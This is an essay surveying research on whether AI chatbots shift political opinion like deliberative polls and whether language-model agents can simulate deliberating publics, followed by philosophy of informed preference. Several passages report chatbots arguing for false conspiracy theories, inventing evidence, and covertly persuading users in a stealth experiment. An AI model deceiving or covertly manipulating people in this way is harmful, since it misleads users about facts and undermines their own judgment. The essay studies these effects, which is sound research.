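A chatbot could produce the same change in opinion as a poll for bad reasons, even if the poll did so for good ones. For example, support for one proposal in the benchmark, a savings bond for newborns, fell at the 2019 event. If a chatbot invented a failed trial of the bonds and support fell by the same amount, it would match the poll perfectly on that proposal. Kroner Dale and colleagues recognise this possibility and recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of whether models give people accurate beliefs and represent different views fairly.

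A chatbot could also differ from the poll because it informed people better. It might draw on research published since the poll, or mention an argument that the booklet left out. Hewitt and colleagues say it would be wrong to penalise a model for this, and they recommend investigating large differences one by one. Facts also change, so they excluded immigration and several other subjects. Since all the data came from Americans, the results may not apply elsewhere.

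For these reasons, they don't want developers to train models to match the polls, and they don't treat a perfect correlation as the ideal. They mainly want the benchmark to flag models whose influence is unrelated to the polls or runs in the opposite direction. This is a sensible use because a warning only has to identify a model that needs investigating, whereas anyone treating a good score as proof of good influence would first have to rule out invented evidence and shared bias.

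### Changing minds with true and false claims

Persuasion experiments show why the content of a conversation matters as much as its effect. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to talk to a model that argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The vast majority of the theories were false, so people changed their minds about as much when the model misled them as when it informed them.

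People were also poor judges of which conversation had informed them. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the arguments stronger and said they had learned more. DeliberationBench asked participants how accurate and compelling they found the chatbot, but these ratings can't show whether it told them the truth.

Telling a standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate claims reduced how much it raised belief when arguing for a conspiracy theory, from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its effect when arguing against a theory stayed about the same. One reason for the drop is that it often refused to argue for the conspiracy or ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for one, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which checking each claim separately would not catch.

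How persuasive an AI is seems to depend more on how much information it gives than on whether that information is true. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK. The most persuasive of their eight strategies was to give people lots of facts and evidence, but it made some models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. When the researchers told another model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive, so the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people.

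A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with people who argue for a living or in competitions. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to short replies at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

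These findings suggest a different explanation for DeliberationBench's results. The chatbots may have moved people by giving them many plausible claims on one side, and the polls may have moved people in the same direction because their experts favoured that side too. Hewitt and colleagues didn't ask their models to persuade anyone, and opinions moved less than in experiments that did, so deliberate persuasion is unlikely. An unintended slant is harder to rule out. Researchers could test for one by having two chatbots argue opposite sides of a proposal, using only accurate claims, and letting each person question both. If opinion ended up in the same place whichever chatbot spoke first, the result would depend less on the slant of any one model.

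All of these experiments paid people to have the conversations. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that, in everyday use, looking for information, writing and processing documents made up 89.5% of what people asked AI to do with political material. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for general use. For eight weeks, some people's chatbots argued against their view of universal basic income, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening.

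This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single conversation openly about basic income moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues point out that suitable openings were rare. Even after they added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of the people whose chatbots had these instructions never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because even if the entire effect came from the other 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations among them. A passing remark in a conversation about something else evidently does much less than a discussion of the policy. Organisers of a deliberative poll can schedule that discussion, but with a chatbot the user has to start it.

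## Can language models simulate a deliberating public?

A deliberative poll takes months and usually covers only a few subjects. In 2017, South Korea held one on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. According to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*, it lasted three months and began with 20,006 phone interviews, but only about 470 people took part in the discussions. If language models could play the participants, researchers could run a poll on any question in an afternoon, then run it again with a different briefing booklet. Hewitt and colleagues still needed thousands of real people to talk to the chatbots they tested, but in a simulated deliberation, language-model agents talk only to one another.

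Some scholars of deliberation favour simulating a deliberation when a real one is unlikely to happen. A health official facing a new virus could read a simulated discussion of travel bans within minutes and ask the affected communities to respond to it. A town that can't afford a citizens' assembly could still see the main arguments. Trainee moderators could also practise on agents. These scholars want simulations to supplement human deliberation, not to decide policy. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) likewise recommends staged debates between agents as a cheap way to explore arguments before involving real people.

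Other researchers have given agents a larger role. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues trained models to stand in for particular individuals in a search for consensus, and concluded that this was feasible. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used a simulated citizens' assembly to set targets for changing an AI model's own preferences. The simulated citizens voted on pairs of outcomes without discussing them. If their votes misrepresented the public, training on those targets would build the mistake into the model.

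*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a simulation meant to represent a public. The agents must start with that public's opinions, including the differences between groups, and they must change their positions because of what other agents say. Otherwise the simulation may represent the wrong people, or the discussion may have no effect on the result.

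### Do agents start with the public's opinions?

Jang and colleagues gave six language models the profiles of 640 fictional Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region. Each profile also included a short life story. Answering as these people, the models chose between two positions on each of eight questions from national surveys about the environment and the low birth rate. Their answers differed from the survey results by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

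The personas' answers were often nearly unanimous. With GPT-6-sol, the main model in the study, almost every persona preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental leave benefits, compared with 61% of real respondents. Only 11% of personas preferred tax benefits for families to cash support, compared with 56% of real respondents.

The personas were no better at reproducing differences between groups. In 110 comparisons, such as men with women, GPT-6-sol got the direction right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with 10 ties. None of the six models got it right in a majority of comparisons. Personas within a group were also too alike. When Jang and colleagues used the original questions, which had more options, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. This is a serious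 fault in a simulated deliberation, since a deliberative poll is supposed to bring together people who disagree.

More detailed profiles did not help much. Without any persona, GPT-6-sol was 41 points from the survey results. Adding age, sex, education and region reduced the gap to 30 points, but adding the life stories left it at 31.

Language models seem to simulate people better when given information from those people. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes agents that Park and colleagues built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The agents reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later, compared with about 70% for agents that had only demographic information. If someone repeats 80% of her answers after two weeks, an interview-based agent would match 68% of her answers (0.85 × 0.8). But someone has to interview each person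 first, which removes much of the saving in time and money.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) also reports a favourable result. Its system got the direction of group differences right 84.3% of the time, though that score gives half credit for an answer that didn't change and covers families of surveys the system had seen in training. The system may do less well on an unfamiliar subject.

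Researchers can also ask a model to estimate directly what percentage of a group would give each answer. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared this with having the model role-play individuals, using 84 questions and 20 demographic groups from a large American survey. The direct estimates were closer to the real distribution of answers in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group, partly because the role-played individuals were too alike.

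Researchers could use a table of percentages to assign opinions to agents, which would then discuss the issue. Jang and colleagues tried something similar with the Korean survey results. When the discussion prompts did not mention the assigned positions, about half the agents ended on the side opposite the one they were assigned. When a single line in the first round stated the position, only 1% to 27% did, depending on the model. The amount of opinion change depended heavily on that one line, and researchers can't tell from the survey results which version is more realistic.

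A simulation can fail a check even when there is no survey to compare it with. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) checked whether simulated opinions about misinformation were logically consistent and matched what people familiar with the subject would expect. None of the nine models passed every check, even with extra training or examples.

### Does the discussion change their answers?

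Jang and colleagues had agents discuss a question in groups of six, with three on each side. Each agent spoke once in each of three rounds and answered a private survey after every round. Between 35% and 50% changed sides, and the agents increasingly replied to one another's points.

The researchers then repeated the exercise with each GPT-6-sol agent seeing only its own earlier statements. The groups ended with nearly the same positions as before.

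| Question (first position) | Agents out of six supporting it after discussion | After speaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Put the environment before growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Use stronger penalties to protect the environment | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Put renewable energy before recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Loosen income limits on housing loans | 5.70 | 5.55 |

In five of the six models, the average difference was clearly less than half an agent per group. The agents changed their answers without hearing anyone else, whereas in the New Haven poll, people who had discussed taxes changed their views and people who had only received the booklet hardly did.

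The discussions had some influence on individual groups, whose results differed more between discussion and monologue than between two runs of the same monologue. This was especially true for environmental penalties, which divided GPT-6-sol's personas most evenly. But these differences mostly cancelled out, so a researcher who looked only at the totals would have learned almost nothing from the discussion.

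Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, found a much larger influence when recreating 100 real discussions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started with a real participant's answer. In a model's ordinary chat mode, 87% of groups ended in full agreement when agents could see each other's messages, compared with 31% when they couldn't. In the model's reasoning mode, the figures were 100% and 91%.

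The type of question may explain the contrast with the Korean study. On a policy question with two options, agents can move to the same side independently because they share a model's leanings. Four cards allow 16 possible selections, so agents are less likely to reach the same one without communicating.

But Shao's agents agreed too often. Of the 45 human groups in which every participant spoke, 51% reached full agreement, compared with 85% of their simulated counterparts in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. When Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "candle", 74% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer.

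Readers of a transcript might not notice these faults. Jang and colleagues found that discussions in which no agent changed sides scored at least as high for justification and respect as those in which many did. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) therefore recommends that, before using agents to predict opinion change, researchers test whether the agents change their answers as people do.

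### The Shin-Kori reactors

Jang and colleagues ran that kind of test on the Shin-Kori poll. The real participants received materials from both sides, heard competing experts and discussed the issue in small groups, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017). They received a 70-page sourcebook by post and met for a final session from 13 to 15 October, according to Participedia, an online record of public participation projects.

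The organisers had released the answers to their first survey, so Jang and colleagues could base agents on real respondents. They chose respondents who together matched the panel's initial opinions, sex and age, and created 498 agents with each model using the respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered a survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and then discussed the issue in groups of six. The table shows the percentage of those who chose a side that wanted to resume construction.

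| | At first | After information | After discussion | After speaking alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

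The agents' starting figures ranged from 29% to 89%, and in all six models a majority ended in favour of halting construction, the opposite of the real result. The most accurate simulation was off by 10.1 points, compared with 2.2 points for a prediction that the panel's first answers would stay the same.

When two groups, such as supporters of different parties, differed by more than five points in the real survey, the models usually identified at the start which group was keener to resume. GPT-6-sol and GPT-6-luna did so in all 21 comparisons. Knowing the respondents' party probably helped, since the Korean personas in the earlier test did not include one. But even a model that ordered the groups correctly could be far off on how many people in each group supported the reactors.

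The real panel's percentages also make its members' opinions look steadier than they were. The undecided share fell from 35.8% of participants at the start to 3.3% at the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. As in the Danish euro poll, many people made up their minds, but the balance between the two sides changed little.

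When Jang and colleagues added an "undecided" option, the share of simulated panelists who chose it also fell during deliberation. With Qwen-3.8-flash, it fell from 31% to 7%, fairly close to the real figures. With Claude-Haiku-5.5, 27% were still undecided at the end, while with GPT-6-sol only 11% were undecided at the start. A simulation may therefore reproduce the drop in undecided people without predicting which side they choose.

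### Memory, sources and limits

A model might match a famous poll because its training data included the result. All six models correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming construction. To see whether this affected the simulation, Jang and colleagues replaced the plant's name with a fictional one and removed or disguised some other identifying details. After these changes, no model came more than 2 points closer to the real result, and three moved 7 to 26 points further away.

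Memory of the result should have led the agents towards resuming, so it doesn't explain why they failed. It may even have made some simulations look better. The disguise was also incomplete, because a model might have recognised the case from the construction costs and recent earthquake that the summaries still included.

In another test, researchers gave each agent an argument against its position and attributed it to the agent itself, an expert, another participant or nobody. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the argument was presented as their own, 75% when it had no source, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. In every model, attributing an argument to another participant made it less persuasive than giving no source.

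This may help explain why discussion added so little. The agents seem to have treated a statement under their own name as a record of what they believed. It would be odd for a person to abandon her position because someone attributed the opposite argument to her. But nobody ran the same test on the real panel, so the result doesn't show that people would respond differently, and people may also discount what strangers tell them.

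Jang and colleagues also tried telling each agent how its real counterpart had first answered. With every model, the final results came closer to the panel's, with 43% to 54% in favour of resuming. The results moved closer mostly because agents took the side they were told to take, so the improvement came from the real survey rather than from the simulated discussion.

The comparison has limits. The agents read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, whereas the human participants had a 70-page sourcebook, experts to question, moderators and three days together. The organisers didn't release individual answers from the later surveys, so researchers can compare only the totals. The discussion tests covered six models and only Korean issues. Jang and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning. Leaving it on might have changed the results, although reasoning made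 Shao's groups less like human ones.

### Other comparisons with real deliberation

Wali and Tayyab used America in One Room, the 2019 weekend in Dallas, to compare changes in people's opinions with changes in the opinions of agents based on the 526 participants. Unlike the people, the agents in the main test only read briefings. Five questions about the competence and honesty of the other party's supporters measured hostility on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants' hostility fell by 0.21 points after the real event. The agents' hostility rose by 0.50 points with GPT-5.1, barely changed with DeepSeek V3, and fell by 1.04 to 1.42 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B.

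GPT-5.1 did better on policy, where it moved in the opposite direction from people on 12 of 47 questions. But when Wali and Tayyab gave agents articles about pasta, gardening and chess instead of political briefings, hostility still fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. So more than half of Gemini's 1.36-point fall after the political briefing might have happened after reading any text.

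Letting the agents talk to each other did not solve the problem. In an exploratory test, discussion reduced the number of hostility questions on which GPT-5.1 moved the wrong way from four to one, but it increased Gemini's exaggeration of the human change from 6.5 times to 18 times. Wali and Tayyab suggest first running a small real poll on the subject and using it to correct the size of the simulated changes. That would be sensible if the errors were stable, but a correction that worked for one model or format could make the errors of another worse. The poll would also reduce the savings from using a simulation.

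Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, compared groups of five agents with 12 real citizens' assemblies. The favourable result was that the agents' discussions scored about as well as human ones for features such as justification and respect (2.94 against 2.98 on a four-point scale). To measure the quality of the groups' reasoning, Flechtner used the Deliberative Reason Index:

DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |r₁ − r₂|

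For each pair of participants, r₁ is the correlation between their ratings of the relevant considerations, and r₂ is the correlation between their rankings of the policies. Suppose two people have similar views on the considerations (r₁ = 0.6) but rank the policies differently (r₂ = 0.2). The difference is 0.4, so the index for this pair is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If their rankings then become more alike and r₂ rises to 0.5, the index rises to 0.8. Two people who disagree about the policies as much as they disagree about the considerations also get a high score.

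The index rose by about 0.10 in the human assemblies but only 0.03 in the simulated ones, even when the agents had detailed instructions on how to deliberate. It rose most on a local question about a bridge and fell on more contested topics such as Swiss healthcare reform. The agents' opinions were also only about a third as diverse as people's at the start, and they grew slightly further apart during discussion, whereas people's grew closer.

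The low diversity isn't surprising, since these agents had no personas. In a small follow-up, Flechtner gave them profiles based on clusters of real participants' answers. This made them more diverse than the human groups, but the index still didn't improve. The agents came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies, while people had moved closer on both. This is early evidence from only three topics and two models, but it suggests that adding diversity isn't enough.

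### Predicting a real panel or an ideal one

Someone could accept that agents fail to predict real panels and still think agents might deliberate better than people. Agents can consider more facts, and they don't get tired or defer to a richer neighbour. On this view, the simulated majority against the Shin-Kori reactors might be closer to what fully informed Koreans would want than the real panel's majority in favour.

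Researchers can check a prediction about a real panel against data once the panel has met, but they can't check a claim about an ideal panel, because nobody can observe the attitudes its members would hold after full consideration. Even a simulation that predicted every real poll perfectly would reproduce the effects of slanted booklets and persuasive speakers.

Consistency tests can still cast doubt on whether a simulated panel is ideal. With GPT-6-luna, disguising the Shin-Kori plant reduced final support for resuming construction from 45% to 19%, though the main arguments stayed the same. A panel that responded only to the merits should not change its mind that much because a power plant has a different name. Failing such a test is stronger evidence against a panel than passing is in its favor, because a panel could give the same biased answer under every name.

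### Finding arguments for people to judge

Jang and colleagues leave open a narrower use of agents, to help people discover arguments. Their GPT-6-sol agents each gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first statements and 4.1 over the whole discussion, and about three-quarters eventually gave reasons for both sides. An advisory board could use a list of these reasons to find what a draft booklet had left out. The agents' opinions wouldn't have to match the public's, because the board wouldn't count how many agents supported each argument.

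The agents could still miss arguments that matter to real people. Jang and colleagues couldn't test for this because their surveys recorded opinions rather than reasons. Comparing the agents' arguments with recordings of a real deliberative poll would show how many of the participants' reasons the agents found, and whether they added any relevant ones. Veri's *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes* proposes a related test of whether models based on real assembly members can express perspectives missing from small groups.

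Agents can also test software that shows people arguments. *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* (Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated voters with a range of opinions to measure how much of the debate a platform's recommendations cover. If voters have submitted 20 distinct reasons on one side and the platform shows someone five of them, coverage for that side is 25%. A coordinated group could make coverage collapse by flooding the platform, which is useful to know before real voters use it. The measure counts only submitted reasons, so a platform could score 100% even if everyone overlooked an important argument.

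## Does an informed opinion deserve more weight than the actual one?

In the 1999 Australian deliberative poll, support for the proposed republic rose to 73%, but 55% of voters rejected it in the referendum. Suppose a well-informed electorate would have voted as the poll indicated. Someone might then argue that the poll came closer to what Australians really wanted, or that it recorded a better opinion. Even if both claims are true, they don't settle whether anyone may act on the poll and ignore the vote.

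### The argument from regret

Ahlstrom-Vij thinks that, for political purposes, people's real preferences are the ones they would have if they were informed. He imagines a voter choosing between two economic policies that differ only in that one sharply reduces immigration. She picks that one because she thinks it will help the economy, but she is mistaken, because immigration tends to help the economy. If she learned this, she would choose the other policy, and if asked whether she had really wanted the first, she could reasonably say no. Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that she chose the first policy without ever preferring it.

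The obvious reply is that she did prefer the policy and then changed her mind. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that a change of mind can't explain her regret. If she only thought now that the policy was bad, her own past support would trouble her no more than a stranger's. But it does trouble her more, and he thinks this is because she let herself down by acting against what she actually preferred.

A simpler explanation is that people feel worse about things they did themselves. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels something that a bystander doesn't, because he was the one driving, not because he betrayed his own preferences.

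People also regret choices because their values have changed. Suppose a man votes for the death penalty because he thinks murderers deserve to die, and later comes to believe that nobody does. He may regret his own vote far more than his neighbour's, although he voted for what he wanted at the time. Regret therefore can't show whether someone has discovered a preference they already had or acquired a new one.

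Regretting an earlier opinion doesn't show that the new one is better informed. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, people who heard a chatbot argue for a conspiracy theory said they had learned more than people who heard it argue against one. A voter who believed a slanted booklet could later regret a sensible vote. Simulations of informed opinion produce no regret at all, because no one in them has actually learned anything.

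The immigration example is still persuasive, probably because the voter wants a strong economy throughout. She chose a policy that wouldn't produce one. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, argues that if accurate information would end someone's desire for a thing, the desire was for the thing "as it is falsely imagined to be". Sobel accepts that the person did want it in the ordinary sense. On this description, the voter changed her preference between the policies but still wanted a strong economy.

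Informed opinion has a good claim to extra weight when new information shows people that a policy won't achieve what they already want. Organisers of deliberative polls could look for such cases by asking participants, before and after the poll, whether they support a policy and what they want it to achieve.

### Can one mind hold all the relevant experiences?

Most philosophical critics of full information argue against the theory that what is good for a person is whatever she would want if fully informed. Ahlstrom-Vij says he isn't defending that theory. But if the idea of a fully informed person makes no sense, researchers can't measure how close anyone is to becoming one.

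Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable, although by 2009 he thought that theories based on informed desires were the most plausible available. His earlier objection was that people can learn some things only through experience, so an adviser comparing two lives would have to know what each is like to live. If she lived them one after the other, the first would affect how she experienced the second. In Sobel's example, someone who has already kissed many times can't find out what a kiss would be like for a person who never has. If the adviser instead forgot each life before starting the next, she would make several judgments from different points of view, and these might not agree.

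Connie Rosati published a similar objection in 1995. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains it with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. A normal person must already be a certain kind of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that she would have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

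Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. *Against utilitarianism*, a post by the writer Gwern, points out that Sobel's argument assumes the adviser must never make a mistake. Without that assumption, she can occasionally contradict herself and still be useful. The post also describes a thesis by Stephen Campbell, who suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. People already do something like this when they choose between careers.

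Living a life may not make someone the best judge of it. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky observes that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he doesn't regard that as a reason to give him heroin.

Deliberative polls and simulations mostly avoid the objection, because people can learn facts such as that foreign aid is 1% of the budget without living another life. Norlin says that Rosati's arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know about the options, and that Rosati might accept a standard based on what the person is capable of knowing. The philosopher Mark Murphy likewise suggested that a theory with a more modest requirement might avoid both Rosati's and Sobel's criticisms. Mansbridge's definition of enlightened preferences is more vulnerable to the objection, since it includes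 what people would learn by living through the results of each option.

A weaker version of the problem can still affect a deliberative poll. Suppose a panel on assisted dying hears from a terminally ill patient who wants the choice and from a disabled woman who fears pressure to die. Whoever speaks first may change how the panel hears the other. In a different context, Sobel (2009) mentions that people who run ice cream tastings might cleanse the tasters' palates and vary the order of the flavours. Poll organisers could randomise the order of the speakers for each group, much as the New Haven poll did with its two topics. If the order affected the groups' final opinions, the organisers should report the results for both orders.

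### Would the informed person still be you?

Rosati also argued that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and that a fully informed version of her might care about other things. Norlin gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self would need empathy to understand how much this upsets them. But if she has no empathy, the advice of an empathetic self may move her no more than the advice of a chocolate-loving self would move someone who hates chocolate. According to Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), Rosati thought a person might protest that her informed self was "not really her", though Rosati was unsure how strong this objection was.

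In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that a person's motives include her ideals. If the blunt friend wishes she were kinder, the judgments of her empathetic self appeal to something she already cares about. This reply doesn't work for someone who has no such wish.

Railton tried to avoid the problem by asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want. Shemmer thinks this is incomplete, because the informed self needs some standard for adapting its own desires to someone in a different position. Suppose the informed self converts to a religion after learning everything, and the facts permit the conversion without requiring it. It would then want the actual self to convert too, even though converting would be unreasonable from the actual self's point of view. Shemmer therefore proposes that advice "loses its status as advice and becomes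 an imposition" unless it has a justification that the actual person, or at least somebody they have good reason to trust, could in principle accept.

A participant in a deliberative poll can judge for herself whether her informed opinion is still her own. She is recognisably the same person after the weekend, and she can usually say what she thinks changed her mind. The objection that an informed opinion isn't the person's own is more serious for simulations. Someone told that people like her would support a tax if they knew more can fairly ask why. She can't find the answer in the regression, because it relates quiz scores to opinions and includes no data on anyone's reasons.

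### Which presentation of the facts?

*Brandt's Definition of Good* (Velleman, 1988) raises a problem for Brandt's proposal that a rational desire is one that survives vivid exposure to the facts. Someone can present the same facts in different words or in pictures, and each presentation may produce different desires. If so, there may be no single set of desires that a person would have if she knew the facts.

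This objection applies to modest studies at least as much as to the ideal, because researchers have to choose how to present the information they give people. KFF told people that aid was about 1% of the budget. The federal budget is roughly $7 trillion, so KFF could also have told them that aid cost about $70 billion, or about $200 for every American. Someone who thinks 1% is tiny may think $70 billion is enormous.

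The best reply is to give people all three figures and explain that they describe the same amount. A person who would have answered "too little" after the first and "too much" after the second then has to decide what she thinks of the amount itself. Researchers could also randomize which figure comes first. If answers still depend on the order, researchers should report a range, because the public may not have one informed opinion about aid.

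A photograph of a starving child is more vivid than a table of mortality rates from the same famine, and nobody can convert one into the other as they can convert percentages into dollars. Leaving out the photograph would not be neutral, because Brandt's test requires vivid information. An advisory board has to decide how much of each to include, and equally fair-minded boards may decide differently.

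### Why should information improve a preference?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked the more basic question of why informed desires should count for more than actual ones. As Sobel explains, Enoch compares informing people's desires to maintaining a watch. Charging the batteries makes sense because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch displays. If the correct time were by definition whatever the watch displayed, there would be no reason to charge them. Enoch argues that the same goes for theories on which something is good for a person because she desires it. If her desires make things good, it is unclear why they would need improving, since that would mean they track a value independent of them, which these theories deny.

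Sobel replies that information gives people an accurate idea of what they are choosing, and that this doesn't require any independent facts about what is valuable. He mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Learning the facts about what their marriage would be like would make her desire respond to the real marriage instead of an imaginary one. Enoch accepts that his objection doesn't damage theories that openly aim to revise the ordinary idea of value.

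The objection has little force against most measurements of informed policy opinion. Whether longer sentences reduce crime doesn't depend on what anybody wants, so information can make people's beliefs about it more accurate, just as charging the watch makes its reading more accurate. The philosopher Donald Hubin would use information only to find the means to things people already want for their own sake. Enoch asks why those basic desires should count and others shouldn't. In politics, a fairly good answer is that people support most policies for their effects, so they have their own reason to want mistakes about those effects corrected.

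This answer doesn't cover changes in what people want for its own sake. A voter who stops caring whether criminals suffer has changed goals, without correcting a mistake about how to achieve the old one. Anyone who calls this change an improvement has to explain why the new goal is better.

### Is informed change moral progress?

A view that gains support when people learn more and hear the other side may not be the better view. John Stuart Mill used informed preference as a test for well-being: if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one, that option is better for her. But Sobel notes that Mill's test sets moral considerations aside, so it can't simply be extended to moral questions.

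Deliberation provides stronger evidence the more often it favours the better position. Suppose someone thinks two moral positions are equally likely to be right, and deliberation moves opinion towards the better one 70% of the time. A shift towards one of them should then raise her confidence in it from 50% to 70%. If deliberation instead favours whichever position is easier to defend in front of strangers, right or wrong, the figure might be 50%, and the shift shouldn't change her confidence.

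Nobody knows the true figure. To estimate it, researchers would need moral questions with agreed answers that the participants didn't already know. Slavery now has an agreed answer, but nobody can hold a deliberative poll among the voters of 1850, and a panel of voters would have left out the slaves anyway. Similarly, the participants in America in One Room discussed immigration without any undocumented immigrants present. Hearing the other side is much weaker evidence of progress when the people with the most at stake aren't there to argue for it.

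There is a stronger case that a change of moral opinion is progress when the old opinion rested on a factual mistake. Someone who supports the death penalty only because she thinks it deters murder should reconsider if she learns that it doesn't, and people can agree on this whatever they think murderers deserve. But a change of opinion often involves both corrected factual beliefs and altered values. Suppose a woman rates a plan for new prisons by multiplying the number of crimes she expects it to prevent by how much preventing each one matters to her.

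| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes she expects it to prevent | 10 | 6 |
| How much each one matters to her | 2 | 1.5 |
| Her rating of the plan | 20 | 9 |

Her rating falls by 11 points. If only her belief had changed, it would have fallen by 8, to 12, which leaves 3 points for her values. If only her values had changed, it would have fallen by 5, to 15, which leaves 6 points for her belief. Corrected facts therefore account for 6 to 8 of the 11 points, and no figure in that range is uniquely correct. Most deliberative polls report only how ratings like the one in the bottom row change, so their results can't be used to separate the effect of corrected facts from the effect of changed values.

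Neblo proposed an indirect way to tell the difference. Ideology should predict people's opinions better after deliberation than before if information merely helps them see which policies fit their fundamental beliefs, and less well if they stop asking "what do I prefer?" and start asking "what should we do?" The test is clever but imperfect, because information alone could also weaken the link with ideology. A conservative who learned that a welfare programme saved money might come to support it without changing any of her values. Neblo also concedes that someone could describe the shift to "we" as people clarifying a preference they already had for fair cooperation.

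There is little direct evidence on whether deliberation changes values. In Neblo's study, cold feelings towards Black people had less influence on students' opinions about affirmative action after they discussed it. The students had no briefing, so this looks like more than a correction of facts, but it doesn't show that the feelings themselves went away. Neblo also decided in advance what would count as an improvement, and he says that non-racists meeting racists halfway would not. He is surely right, but then the judgment that the students improved depends on a prior belief about racism, and the change in the students is not evidence for that belief.

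Other results are mixed. Democrats and Republicans felt much warmer towards each other after America in One Room, and learning about policy doesn't obviously explain that change. In the CGO's immigration experiment, people accepted the corrected facts but kept much the same attitudes. In the citizens' assemblies that Flechtner studied, people moved closer together on policy and on the considerations they thought relevant, but such considerations usually include both values and factual beliefs.

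Researchers could get better evidence of whether values changed by asking questions that stipulate the facts. For example, they could ask participants whether they would prefer long or short sentences if both prevented exactly the same number of crimes and cost the same. Learning about deterrence shouldn't affect the answer. If many participants answered differently after the weekend, and a control group didn't, the participants' values would probably have changed.

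### Modelled democracy

People can have better opinions without having the right to rule. David Estlund holds that a political arrangement is legitimate only if no one could reasonably object to it. He used this requirement against Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, because someone could reasonably suspect that the educated share the biases of the wealthy or the white. Jason Brennan would limit political power to citizens who can demonstrate competence. He argues that people have a right not to be subject to high-stakes decisions by incompetent voters, but admits that his proposal fails Estlund's requirement.

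Ahlstrom-Vij designed modelled democracy to pass this test. Instead of casting a ballot, every citizen would have a long interview about her political preferences and answer questions about politics. A statistical model would then estimate how everyone would have voted if informed, and that estimate would decide the election. Brennan briefly discusses a similar idea, which he calls "government by simulated oracle", and classes it as a form of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Ahlstrom-Vij rejects that classification, arguing that nobody loses the right to take part and the result reflects everyone's real preferences.

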